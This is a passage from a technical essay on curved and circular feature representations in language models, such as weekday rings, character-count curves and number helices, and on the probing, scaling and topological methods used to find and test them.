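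A model could instead give each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The vectors could then be short, but they would take up 150 dimensions for one quantity. This would also put 42 as far from 43 as from 120, which is a drawback for a model whose count is only accurate to about 5 characters.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise:

| Arrangement of 150 counts, with neighbours δ apart | Dimensions | Greatest distance from the origin |
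|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 75δ |
| Circle | 2 | 24δ |
| Three circles of equal size, with one, two and three turns | 6 | 11δ |
| Perpendicular directions | 150 | 0.7δ |

In the third arrangement, the curve goes around one circle once, a second circle twice and a third circle three times as the count runs from 1 to 150. These closed curves would put 150 next to 1, so a model that counts characters would need to leave a gap between them, which changes the figures a little.

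The extra dimensions also let later layers compute more functions of the quantity. A layer's basic operation is a weighted sum of the coordinates it receives. If a quantity z lies on a line, every such sum rises or falls steadily with z. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) points out that a curve with coordinates proportional to z, z², z³ and so on up to zᵏ would let a weighted sum produce any polynomial up to degree k. Similarly, if the coordinates are waves in z, a weighted sum can peak at one value of z and be low elsewhere.

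### Seven days in three dimensions

The week is small enough to work through in full. Suppose that each day should have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days before and after it, and 0 with the other four. Similarity here means the dot product of two vectors. The desired similarities form a 7-by-7 matrix in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place:

S = [1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5], then [0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0], and so on

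An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of seven numbers, one per day, that the matrix multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue. Because the rows are shifted copies of each other, the eigenvectors are waves that repeat a whole number of times per week. The wave with k cycles has the eigenvalue

λ_k = 1 + cos(2πk/7)

For k = 0, the wave is a constant and the eigenvalue is 2. For k = 1, 2 and 3, the eigenvalues are 1.623, 0.777 and 0.099, and each occurs twice, once for a cosine and once for a sine. No eigenvalue is zero, so reproducing the desired similarities exactly takes all seven dimensions.

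If the model has only three dimensions for the week, the best approximation, measured by squared error, keeps the three largest eigenvalues. These belong to the constant and the pair with one cycle per week. The constant shifts all seven days by the same amount, so it does not help to distinguish them. The pair gives day k coordinates proportional to cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), which are the corners of a regular heptagon. The similarity of two days that are d days apart becomes

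s(d) = (1/7)·[2 + 2·1.623·cos(2πd/7)]

The following table also shows the result of keeping the pair with two cycles, which requires five dimensions:

| Days apart | Desired similarity | Three dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

The circle depends on the similarity of neighbouring days. If every pair of different days had similarity 0, all seven eigenvalues would be 1, and no wave would be a better choice than any other.

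### Ringing and the seam of a baseball

In three dimensions, Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.13 instead of the desired 0. In five dimensions, the similarity dips just below zero and then rises just above it. This is a small example of the ringing that Gurnee and colleagues saw in the counting curves. A similarity that is high for neighbours and zero for everything else forms a narrow peak, which is a sum of many waves that cancel out away from the peak. Without the fastest waves, the rest don't fully cancel, which leaves ripples on both sides.

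Gurnee and colleagues did the same calculation with 150 points around a circle. When they kept only the five largest eigenvectors, the similarities rose and fell with distance around the circle, an effect called ringing, and the circle looked rippled in a three-dimensional plot. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings in their similarities. The curve bent more with more dimensions or fewer attracting neighbours.

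On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the result was a closed curve like the seam of a baseball. One can draw such a curve from the first two waves of the weekly example:

(cos θ, sin θ, c·cos 2θ)

This curve is a circle when seen from above, and it rises and falls twice per turn by an amount that depends on c. Gurnee and colleagues found the same shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of row and column numbers in tables. The embeddings for tokens from 1 to 14 characters long also formed a circle in the first two principal components and oscillated in the third.

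The character-count curve is close to a sum of waves. Fourier components explained at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. Part of the gap probably arises because the curve distinguishes counts less finely further along the line, while a plain sum of waves treats all counts alike. From one early layer to the next, the peaks in similarity became narrower and the rings grew, as the argument predicts for a curve that separates its values more finely.

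Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves "optimal", but the curves are optimal relative to a pattern of similarities that they chose. They also chose the strength of the forces in their simulation. Their argument shows that ripples follow if a model must represent neighbouring values as similar and distant values as unrelated in only a few dimensions. It doesn't explain why neighbouring values should be similar. The reason is fairly clear for character counts, because lines of 41 and 42 characters nearly always call for the same prediction, but it is less clear why a model should represent March as similar to April.

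### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues also start from the similarity of neighbours, and ask what distance along a curve means. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the dates of the year and the number of days between them. They first assume that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and change together continuously. Under this assumption, dates must lie on a closed loop because they return to their starting point, and the years of a century must lie on an open curve.

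The second assumption is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. In symbols, the similarity is g(d²), where g has a negative slope at 0. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for small d

squared distance ≈ −2·g′(0)·d²

A short step in value therefore covers a proportional length of curve. Adding up many short steps gives their main theorem: the length of any path along the curve is √(−2·g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the values. The curve can bend in any way that satisfies the assumptions, and length along it will still be proportional to distance through the values.

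The team tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI model that turns a text into a single vector. They also tested it on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, using the cluster of dictionary features that Engels and colleagues had found. They estimated distances along each curve by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. For dates, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. The colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel but gave only weak support for the theorem.

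The years were in almost perfect order along their curve, but recent years were further apart than early ones. The fit became much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the team replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. The team adopted this scale because the ordinary one had failed on the same data, so the result describes GPT-2's curve well but is weak confirmation of the theorem.

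The theorem concerns lengths along the curve because straight-line similarity can be misleading over longer distances. For dates far apart, similarity no longer followed the calendar, as expected of a rippled curve. Modell and colleagues also plotted the weekday and month representations from Mistral 7B in three dimensions. Both shapes bent noticeably through the third component, which the well-known plots of flat circles don't show.

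### Circles from word counts

The similarity of March and April may come from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, examined how often pairs of words occur close together in Wikipedia. They measured the association between words i and j as

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / [½·(P_ij + P_i·P_j)]

Here P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words, and P_ij is the frequency with which they appear near each other. M_ij is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. Older language models such as word2vec learn one fixed vector per word from pairs of nearby words alone. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that such models learn the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

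Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January would then be as strongly associated with March as June is with August. This gives the months a matrix of shifted rows, like the one for the seven days, so its eigenvectors are again waves. If the association also fades exponentially with distance, the wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

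a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly the association fades, in units of half a year. The formula is exact in the limit of many evenly spaced words. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first two principal components show a circle and the faster waves add ripples to it. By this formula, the second wave always has at least half the amplitude of the first, so a perfectly flat circle would be surprising.

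Years do not repeat, so they need a separate proof, which gives an open curve made of waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can recover a value such as the year from these waves, with a squared error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components.

The team estimated σ from the word statistics, predicted the curves, and compared them with word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For months and for the years from 1700 to 2020, the predicted shapes matched both well, with some exceptions. The word vector for "May" was out of place because "may" is also a verb, while Gemma could use context to separate the two meanings. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, perhaps because Wikipedia contains so much text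 about them.

The researchers set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the altered matrix. Surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so such words provide enough information to place the months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but a list of number words was not.

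In their mathematical model of this effect, the frequency of each seasonal word varies with the time of year. The eigenvalues for the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries that relate months to one another hardly affects these eigenvalues. A circle of months could therefore arise even if writers never mentioned two months together.

The theory applies to word vectors, which don't depend on context. It also succeeds with Gemma, but the proofs don't cover that result, which rests on one prompt template per concept. The theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text. A weaker version allows negative eigenvalues, but the predictions usually get the overall size of the waves wrong, though they get the relative strengths right.

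### When a network keeps the circle

Word statistics contain a circle of months, but a network with enough capacity might not preserve it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) investigated when a network does. The usual account of superposition treats overlap between feature directions as noise that the network must suppress. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that correlated features sometimes merge in a "PCA-like" way, but offered no general theory of such cases.

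Prieto and colleagues divided Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. They then trained a network to compress this list into a smaller number of dimensions and rebuild it. The network rebuilds word i as

ReLU(‖w_i‖²·f_i + Σ (w_i·w_j)·f_j + b_i), summed over all other words j

where f_i is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, w_i is its learned direction, b_i is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The sum is the interference from other words. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of one raises the score of the other, which usually helps because they tend to appear together.

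The months formed a circle when the team applied PCA to the word lists, without using a network. They formed the same circle in the directions learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. The team also found a circle of months in a small transformer trained to report which words had appeared so far.

The circle depended on how many dimensions the network had. In an artificial version with twelve features, networks with up to five dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions placed them in opposite pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the months also stopped forming a circle as the number of dimensions grew, while Roman numerals stayed in order at higher numbers of dimensions. The circular pattern comes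 from the statistics of the text, and the shortage of dimensions leads the network to keep it.

### What a circle is evidence of

Prieto and colleagues contrast the circle of months with circles that arise because a network needs them for a calculation. They trained a network on addition modulo 113, much as Nanda and colleagues had. Each pair of numbers appears only once in this task, so no two numbers appear together more often than any others. The network still learned circles, and without the circular coordinates its accuracy fell from 100 to 3 per cent. In a similar experiment, a network that learned the relative directions of American cities arranged the cities like a map, and it relied on the map coordinates almost as heavily.

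A circle in a language model could come from word statistics or from computation the model does with it. Word vectors and tables of word counts both contain a circle of months, though neither does calendar arithmetic. Finding a circle in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it. GPT-2 small, for example, has the circle of months but can't answer questions about months. But a circle that comes from word statistics may still be useful to a model, as the interventions on weekdays in Mistral 7B suggest, so knowing a circle's origin doesn't show whether the model uses it.

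Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a shape matches the pattern in which the quantity's values occur together in the data. This check works for modular addition, where the data contain no such pattern. It can't show why a model places weekdays on a circle, because their names probably occur together in a circular pattern and people also ask models to calculate with them.

The character count is easier to interpret. Karkada and colleagues list rippled counting curves among the phenomena they want to explain, but their tests use words, and no word in the text marks the 42nd character of a line. Associations between words therefore cannot place a count of 42 next to a count of 41 as they place March next to April. This makes a functional explanation of the curve more plausible, even without evidence from interventions.

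## What did each discovery assume before it began?

"By hand" covers several kinds of help, from labelling every activation with its number to recognising the calendar in a finished plot. The cases are easier to compare if one separates seven things that researchers can supply:

- the concept, such as the decision to study weekdays
- the input texts, if researchers write, choose or alter them so that the concept varies
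- the value labels, which record that one activation belongs to Monday, or another to a count of 42 characters
- the order of the values
- the period or shape, such as a repeat after seven days, or a circle
- the layer and token at which to read the activations
- the test of success, or what has to happen before researchers call something a discovery

These inputs overlap. Labeling values requires a concept, and a period requires an order. Numeric labels also supply the order of the values, but the order of the days has to be known separately, since sorting their names alphabetically would put Friday first.

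In the table below, "find" marks an input the researchers needed to produce the shape, and "confirm" marks one they needed only afterwards, to recognise or test the shape.

| Prior input | Calendar circles by clustering | Calendar circles by probe | Number helix | Character count | Line width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Confirm | Find | Find | Find | Find |
| Input texts | Not needed | Find | Find | Find | Find |
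| Value labels | Confirm | Find | Find | Find | Find |
| Order of the values | Confirm | Find | Find | Confirm | Confirm |
| Period or shape | Confirm | Find | Find | Not needed | Not needed |
| Layer and token | Find (layer only) | Find | Find | Find (layer only) | Find |
| Test of success | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |

Researchers chose a layer in every case, though not always with the concept in mind. For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders at layers 8, 16 and 24 of 32 to cover as much of the model as possible. To study line width, Gurnee and colleagues also had to choose the right token, the line break, and they set the widths themselves by rewrapping the text.

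### Where the help came in

The clustering route has only one "find" in its column, fewer than any other route. The column lists the calendar only as a means of recognising the ring, but that recognition was necessary. If the seven words had been in a language the researchers could not read, they would still have seen a ring, but they could not have said whether neighbours on it were neighbours in meaning, which is what made the finding convincing. Most of the clusters that scored higher than the weekdays may likewise have structure that researchers can see but not interpret.

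The published algorithm ends with a statistical test instead of human inspection. Run that way, it would return a list of clusters that seem to need more than one dimension, but someone would still have to work out what each cluster represents.

The probe and the helix required the most prior information, but mainly for the interventions, because PCA had already shown a ring without being given the order or the period.

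The first Fourier transform used to find the helix already assumed an order for the numbers. The method therefore works only for concepts whose values someone can list in order beforehand. That order must also match the one the network uses, which for modular multiplication is not the usual numerical order.

The test of success also slightly influenced the shape of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried every combination of one, two, three or four periods, and for each number of periods they kept the combination with the largest average patching effect. Their results for simpler helices depend on this choice, but their main result does not, because it uses all four periods and there is only one such combination.

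Finding the counting curves required both label-free dictionary features, to identify which quantities the model tracks, and exact labels, to draw the curves.

Nobody had to guess the shape of these curves, because the averages for the labelled counts showed it. Good labels can therefore replace a guess about shape, but someone still has to choose which concept to label.

### Are the known cases typical?

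Days, months and numbers have an order that people learn as children. This made the shapes easy to look for and recognise, so the known cases may not be typical of what language models contain.

Engels and colleagues picked out five rings from roughly 2,500 clusters, or 0.2 per cent. That share depends on what the people looking at the plots could recognise, so it is not an estimate of how common curved features are.

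The plots favoured concepts whose values are words, such as "Monday", because the team coloured each point by its token. This would not have worked for character count. Almost any word can end at the 42nd character of a line, so even a perfectly ordered curve would have looked like a random mixture of colours. The same is true of any quantity that depends on the context rather than the current word, such as how formal a text is or how close a story is to its end. Nobody knows whether models place such quantities on curves, but if they do, this search would probably have missed them. Automatic descriptions might miss them too, as they often did with the position features that T-Tech studied.

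Among the concepts that people recognised, weekdays and months are also both short, closed lists of words, and neighbouring items in each list tend to appear in similar texts. Both properties could make their rings neater than the average feature manifold. A researcher who generalised from these cases might expect most curves to be flat circles with well-separated points, and build a search method that finds little else.

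This selection makes the cases a poor basis for claims about how many curved features a model has or what they usually look like. It does not weaken the evidence about the individual cases. For example, the evidence from the weekday interventions on Mistral 7B does not depend on how the researchers came to study weekdays.

### Testing a list of candidate shapes

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) explicitly list several possible shapes and measure which fits best, instead of fitting only one expected shape.

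The prompts describe three people and give a time for each. For example, a prompt might include "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and end with "The first person that took a bus was". The label for this prompt is the correct person's date, scaled from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. Other prompts use times of day, durations, frequencies such as "every day", or events of the twentieth century.

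The team considered seven candidate shapes: a straight line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a ring on which distance is counted in steps, and a set of separate clusters. Each candidate is defined by the distance d that it assigns to two labels. If the labels differ by δ, four of these distances are:

- line: d = δ
- semicircle: d = 2·sin(πδ/2)
- circle: d = 2·sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ))
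- clusters: d = 0 if the labels are equal, and 1 otherwise

The first and last days of the year are 1 apart on the line, 2 apart on the semicircle and 0 apart on the circle.

The next step turns these ideal distances into ideal positions. This is the job of multi-dimensional scaling, an old statistical method that places points so that the distances between them match a given table. If D contains the squared ideal distances and H is the matrix that subtracts averages, the method computes

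B = −½·H·D·H

and multiplies each of the leading eigenvectors of B by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the coordinates Y of the ideal points. Tiblias and colleagues kept three dimensions, enough for four equally distant clusters, which form a tetrahedron. So far, the procedure has used only the labels.

The activations X come in when the team fits a linear projection W that maps them as closely as possible to the ideal positions:

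minimise ‖X·Wᵀ − Y‖² + α·‖W‖²

X and Y are centred, and the second term, with α = 0.1, discourages overfitting. This is a linear probe whose targets come from the candidate shape. For the circle, it is nearly the same as the circular probe that Engels and colleagues used.

Finally, the team applies W to activations that it left out of the fit, and compares the distances between the projected points with the ideal ones. The result is called stress:

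S = Σ(‖W·x_i − W·x_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

Both sums run over all pairs of examples. Stress is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 if the projection puts every point in the same place. The team reports −log S, so a higher score is better.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two best candidates for six of the tasks were:

| Task | Best shape | Score | Second-best shape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put dates in order | Circle | 2.27 | Ring counted in steps | 2.21 |
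| Match a date to a season | Clusters | 6.85 | Semicircle | 6.55 |
| Work out which activity ends first | Logarithmic line | 2.94 | Logarithmic semicircle | 2.35 |
| Put historical events in order | Semicircle | 1.99 | Logarithmic semicircle | 1.92 |
| Compare times of day | Circle | 1.21 | Ring counted in steps | 1.14 |
| Match a time to a part of the day | Clusters | 6.98 | Circle | 6.94 |

The winning shapes were largely the same in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and in Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. But the shape depended on the question. At the prompt's last token, the dates formed a circle when the question was who had acted first, and clusters when it was who had acted in a given season. A search for the shape of a date could therefore find different shapes in different prompts.

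Tiblias and colleagues say that the logarithmic result for durations may have come from the prompts, where the durations were spaced roughly logarithmically, from days to weeks to years.

### How much a winning score shows

Several scores in the table are very close. In an ordinary cross-validation, the best shape for most tasks was statistically indistinguishable from those ranked second to fourth. The team separated them by resampling the data 500 times, which makes each shape's average score more precise but adds no new prompts. So the circle may reliably beat the ring counted in steps by 0.06 on these data without being a better description of the model.

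To check that the method does not find shapes that aren't there, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and fitted the best shape again. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score fell from 1.93 to 1.00 for dates and by 4.5 for seasons. For time of day, it fell only from 1.21 to 0.99, and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 1.04 to 0.98. The circle was still the best of the seven candidates for time of day, but it fitted the real labels hardly better than the shuffled ones. They also report finding no well-organised shape for time of day at the end of the prompt, despite a clear circle at the token that gives the time.

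Shuffling the labels completely breaks their link to the activations. A stricter control would keep all examples of one value together but swap the labels between values, so that, for example, every date in March is labeled October. As with the circular probe, a linear projection could fit a ring in any order to seven weekdays that lie at right angles to one another. The ordinary shuffle would not reveal this, because it also gives different labels to examples of the same day. Swapping the labels consistently would reveal it, because the ring would fit just as well in the wrong order.

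Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the models use what the method finds. They added random noise to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's first-layer activations at the end of the date or time. Noise confined to the subspace the method had found lowered accuracy, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the subspace matters, but weak evidence about the shape of the representation within it, since noise would disturb a position on a line as much as one on a circle.

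Among the Llama models that performed better than chance, higher scores correlated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51). Tasks with few categories, such as seasons, have much higher scores than the others in every model, so differences between tasks may explain part of this correlation. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly performed no better than chance, but their representations still had well-defined shapes, much like GPT-2's circle of weekdays.

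### When the true shape is not on the list

The method ranks the candidates it receives, so one of them usually comes first even if all of them are wrong. The problem is sometimes visible in the scores. When the prompts asked whether a date fell in a warm or a cold month, the labels had only two values, and six of the seven shapes scored exactly the same. The circle scored zero because it places the labels 0 and 1 at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for such questions.

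A more serious problem is that a candidate can score well by matching only part of the true shape. For example, a projection that ignores the height of the baseball-seam curve turns it into a perfect circle. The circle would therefore be chosen with almost no stress, and the result wouldn't show that the model's curve also rises and falls. Low stress shows that a candidate is one linear view of the activations, but that view may be incomplete.

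The number helix has both a linear component and a circle with a period of 100, so the candidate line and the candidate circle could both score well on the numbers from 0 to 99. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that close scores might mean a model keeps several valid representations and selects among them, but a single curve with several components could produce the same scores.

Their experiment on cities shows how much the list of candidates matters. They compared a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere scored highest in all three models, at 2.14 to 2.29, but the others scored 1.77 to 2.12, which is good by the standards of the earlier tasks. If the team had not thought of a sphere, they could not have told from the other scores that a better shape was missing.

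Comparison with a method that assumes no shape can provide such a warning, as it did when the number helix was compared with principal components. Stress has no such baseline because it is used only to compare candidate shapes with one another.

### Learning the shape from labelled examples

Alexander Modell's Manifold Probe, described in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, requires a value for every example, such as a song's release date or a town's coordinates. Researchers must also specify how the values relate to one another, for instance that 1975 lies between 1970 and 1980. Of the items in the table at the start of this section, they must still supply the concept, texts, labels, order, layer and token, but not the period or the shape in activation space.

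An ordinary linear probe for release dates learns to predict the year itself. The Manifold Probe also learns what to predict. It looks for a function f of the year z, together with a direction w and an offset b, that minimise

Σ(f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)² + λ_w·‖w‖² + λ_f·∫f″(z)² dz

Here x_i is the activation for example i. The last two terms penalise large weights and functions that bend sharply, and the data determine how strong these penalties should be. The function f must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise setting f to zero everywhere could make the error vanish.

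After finding the function that the activations predict best, the probe looks for another one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For each function f_k, a second regression finds the direction u_k in which the activations change as f_k changes. The curve is then

φ(z) = u_1·f_1(z) + u_2·f_2(z) + …

If the years lay on a straight line in activation space, one function would be enough. For a circle, the probe should find a sine and a cosine without being given the period. A rapidly repeating property, such as the last digit of a number, would be harder to find because it requires sharp bends, which are penalized.

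Modell applied the probe to 29,503 songs, films and books and to 17,381 places in the United States, using activations from Llama 2 7B. At layer 16, the best-predicted function of time was close to the year itself, so a plain linear probe had found real structure. The other functions carried further information. After a rotation that made each function close to zero for most years, five functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. On held-out examples, linear predictions explained 34 to 44 per cent of the variance in these five functions.

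The results for places better illustrate what a fixed target can miss. Earlier work had probed for latitude and longitude, but the new probe found a function of location that the activations predict more accurately than either. The researcher had chosen location as the concept, but the labels contained only coordinates and no state borders. After rotation, many of the 32 functions the probe kept were still concentrated on individual states.

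Modell also used a three-dimensional version of the time curve to steer the model. For 1,400 works, he added a multiple of φ(z) to the activation at the end of the title and measured the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target z. Steering had some success, especially around layers 8 and 14, but no effect from layer 20 onwards. He compared it with unsteered runs, not with steering along a straight line, so the experiment shows that the curve's directions influence the answer but doesn't show whether its bends do.

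The probe's mathematical justification assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. That is doubtful for release dates because musical genres come and go. A model's representation of hip-hop could help predict the year and so become part of the supposed time curve. The probe also needs many more examples than dimensions, which Modell puts at perhaps tens of thousands for the most advanced models. When there are too few examples, he suggests reducing the activations with PCA first. That could discard a curve like the circle of answer days in Mistral 7B, which varies less than other information in the same activations.

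## What would a method without labels have to recover?

Unlike the Manifold Probe, a method without labels would have to replace the labels, the choice of token and much of the recognition that people supplied in the known cases, which suggest ten requirements:

| What the method has to do | Evidence from the known cases |
|---|---|
| Gather the fragments of one curve | Ten dictionary features share the character count |
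| Look past the direction of largest variance | Feature strength or clock time took up the first component, ahead of the weekday ring |
| Combine several periods into one quantity | The number helix has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 |
| Tell a closed curve from an open one | December leads back to January, but 1999 does not lead back to 1900 |
| Recover the order of the values | On one circle in a modular-addition network, each number's neighbours were 8 away |
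| Find quantities that appear only at certain tokens | Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the line width only on newlines |
| Find quantities that no word names | Almost any word can end at the 42nd character of a line |
| Tell separate clusters from a filled curve | The weekdays seem to be seven states with nothing between them |
| Relate one curve to another | A boundary head rotates the count curve onto the width curve |
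| Show that the model uses the shape | GPT-2 small has a ring of months but can't do calendar arithmetic |

Some of these requirements make others harder. Bhalla and colleagues found that most of their autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B split the years into features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and features for the decade. A feature for years ending in 3 and a feature for the 1910s are active together only in 1913. A method that joins features only if they cover neighbouring stretches of a curve could easily fail to join these two, even though both describe the year.

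A method also has to recover how the periods are related. Suppose it finds the number helix's circles with periods of 10 and 100 but treats them as two separate features. If positions on the two circles could vary independently, whole numbers would produce 1,000 combinations. Only 100 occur, because a number's position on the period-100 circle determines its position on the period-10 circle. The method has to detect this dependence to report one quantity instead of two.

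The shape can also change with the prompt. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told language models that the days of the week had a new order, such as one beginning with Wednesday and Monday. They averaged each day's activations at the end of the prompt and compared the distances between these averages with the distances expected on a ring. In Google's Gemma-31B, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a ring in the new order and −0.03 for one in calendar order. But the calendar order remained at the token for the day itself. When the prompt arranged the same seven days in a tree of parents and children, the activations grouped them by level. Some smaller models kept the calendar order. A method that pools activations from many contexts and tokens could blend several such arrangements into a shape that the model never uses.

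### What geometry cannot supply

Rotating a ring in its own plane, or reflecting it, leaves every distance between its points unchanged. The distances can therefore show that one point lies between two others, but not which point is Monday or which way the week runs. They also can't show that the points are days, since seven musical notes could form the same ring. On an open curve the two ends are easy to find, but the shape doesn't show which one is the beginning.

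Existing topological methods can assign each point on a loop an angle, measured from an arbitrary starting point, but they don't show what the angle represents. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) addresses this problem with CIRCOL, a method that compares the loop with a list of candidate angles supplied by a scientist. CIRCOL can also report that none of the candidates explains the loop. The paper tests CIRCOL on synthetic data, simulated molecules and recordings of neurons that track the direction of an animal's head, but not on language models. To identify a loop of weekdays in a language model, a researcher would still have to think of "day of the week" and put it on the list.

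A model's behaviour can provide some of the information that is missing without labels. When David and Fomin replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another, Gemma-31B output the day after the substitute. Researchers can use an experiment like this to find which direction around a ring means "next", but only if they already know that the ring represents days and can ask the model a question about them.

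The zero point may be a convention or a fact about the model. A ring of days doesn't need a first day, but a model that converts days to numbers before adding them, as Llama-3.1-8B seems to, has to start counting from some day. Experiments on its computation might show which day that is, though the results so far conflict.

### How strong is the evidence from order?

Seven days can be listed in 7! = 5,040 orders. Each ring accounts for 14 of these lists, because one can start at any of seven days and go in either direction. That leaves 5,040/14 = 360 different rings. In general, n items can form (n − 1)!/2 rings, so the chance of finding the right order by luck falls quickly as n grows:

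| | Seven days | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Different orders around a ring | 360 | 19,958,400 |
| Chance of the exact calendar order | 1 in 360 | 1 in 19,958,400 |
| Chance if one swap of neighbours is allowed | 1 in 45 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Expected false matches in 1,000 unrelated sets | 2.8 | 0.00005 |

A single ring of weekdays is good evidence if researchers looked at only one set of seven items. In a search through 1,000 unrelated sets of seven, each with a known cyclic order, about three would appear in the correct order by chance, with a 94 per cent chance of at least one. A common correction for repeated testing divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. Under it, a ring of seven in perfect order is significant only if the search covered 18 sets or fewer.

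David and Fomin ran into the same limit when they shuffled the names of the days and recomputed their correlation. About 15 of 2,000 shuffles gave as high a correlation as the real names, mostly because they produced the same ring with a different start or direction. With twelve items, no shuffle did as well.

Engels and colleagues had far fewer than 2,500 chances to find a false week, because few of the roughly 2,500 clusters they looked at could have contained seven items with a known cyclic order. Choosing the clearest of several planes for each cluster did give them some extra chances. With three independent planes, the chance of the days falling in order by accident would rise to about 1 in 120. The ring in a second model adds evidence, but multiplying the two probabilities would overstate it, because an accident of the training text could affect both models in the same way.

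The calculation treats all orders as equally likely, so a match is evidence only against a chance arrangement. The check also requires knowing which point is which day, so a finding made without labels still needs labels for confirmation. It helps if researchers use the labels only after the search is finished, so that they can't influence what it finds.

### What topological tests measure

Persistent homology, which revealed the structure in a network that adds modulo 197, links every pair of points closer than a distance ε and fills in every triangle whose three corners are linked. It records which separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows exist as ε grows.

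Seven points on a ring of radius 1 stay separate until ε reaches 0.87, when neighbouring days link up to form one loop. The loop disappears at 1.95, when days three apart link up and triangles cover the centre. In a cloud without structure, loops tend to disappear soon after they form, so a long-lived loop suggests a closed curve. How long the pieces stay separate also helps distinguish a ring densely filled with points, where they would merge almost immediately, from seven tight clusters, which would stay apart for longer.

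A search for loops would miss some shapes. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 2 represents the positions of stars on a sphere. Any loop on a sphere can shrink to a point, so a test for spheres has to look for the hollow inside the sphere.

Distances in the full activation space can also hide a ring. In the prompts that Gupta and colleagues used to combine clock times with weekdays, the plane of the ring held only 25 per cent of the variance, so on average three quarters of the squared distance between two activations came from other directions. To reveal the ring, someone has to isolate the right subspace or average over many prompts for each day, and averaging requires labels.

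David and Fomin took such averages for everyday nouns that their prompts arranged in a cycle. The main loop lasted 8 to 11 times as long as in random points. They treat this only as a confirmation, because 7 to 12 points are few for a topological test. To tell closed curves from open ones, they relied more on a closure ratio, which divides the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours. A ratio near 1 indicates a closed ring. For weekdays in a new order, the ratio in Gemma-31B was 2.09 when the prompt gave only a list, and 1.09 when the prompt added that the last day leads back to the first. Calculating this ratio requires knowing which items are first and last.

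Other topological studies of neural networks measure the shape of a whole cloud of activations rather than the curve of one quantity. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) takes the final-token activations of 250 prompts at several points in training and summarises the cloud's shape in 41 numbers. *TIPS* (2026) analyses the cloud formed by the tokens of a single question. *HOLE* (2025) uses the same mathematics to visualise a network's activations. A loop in any of these clouds could come from one feature or from several together.

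### What existing benchmarks measure

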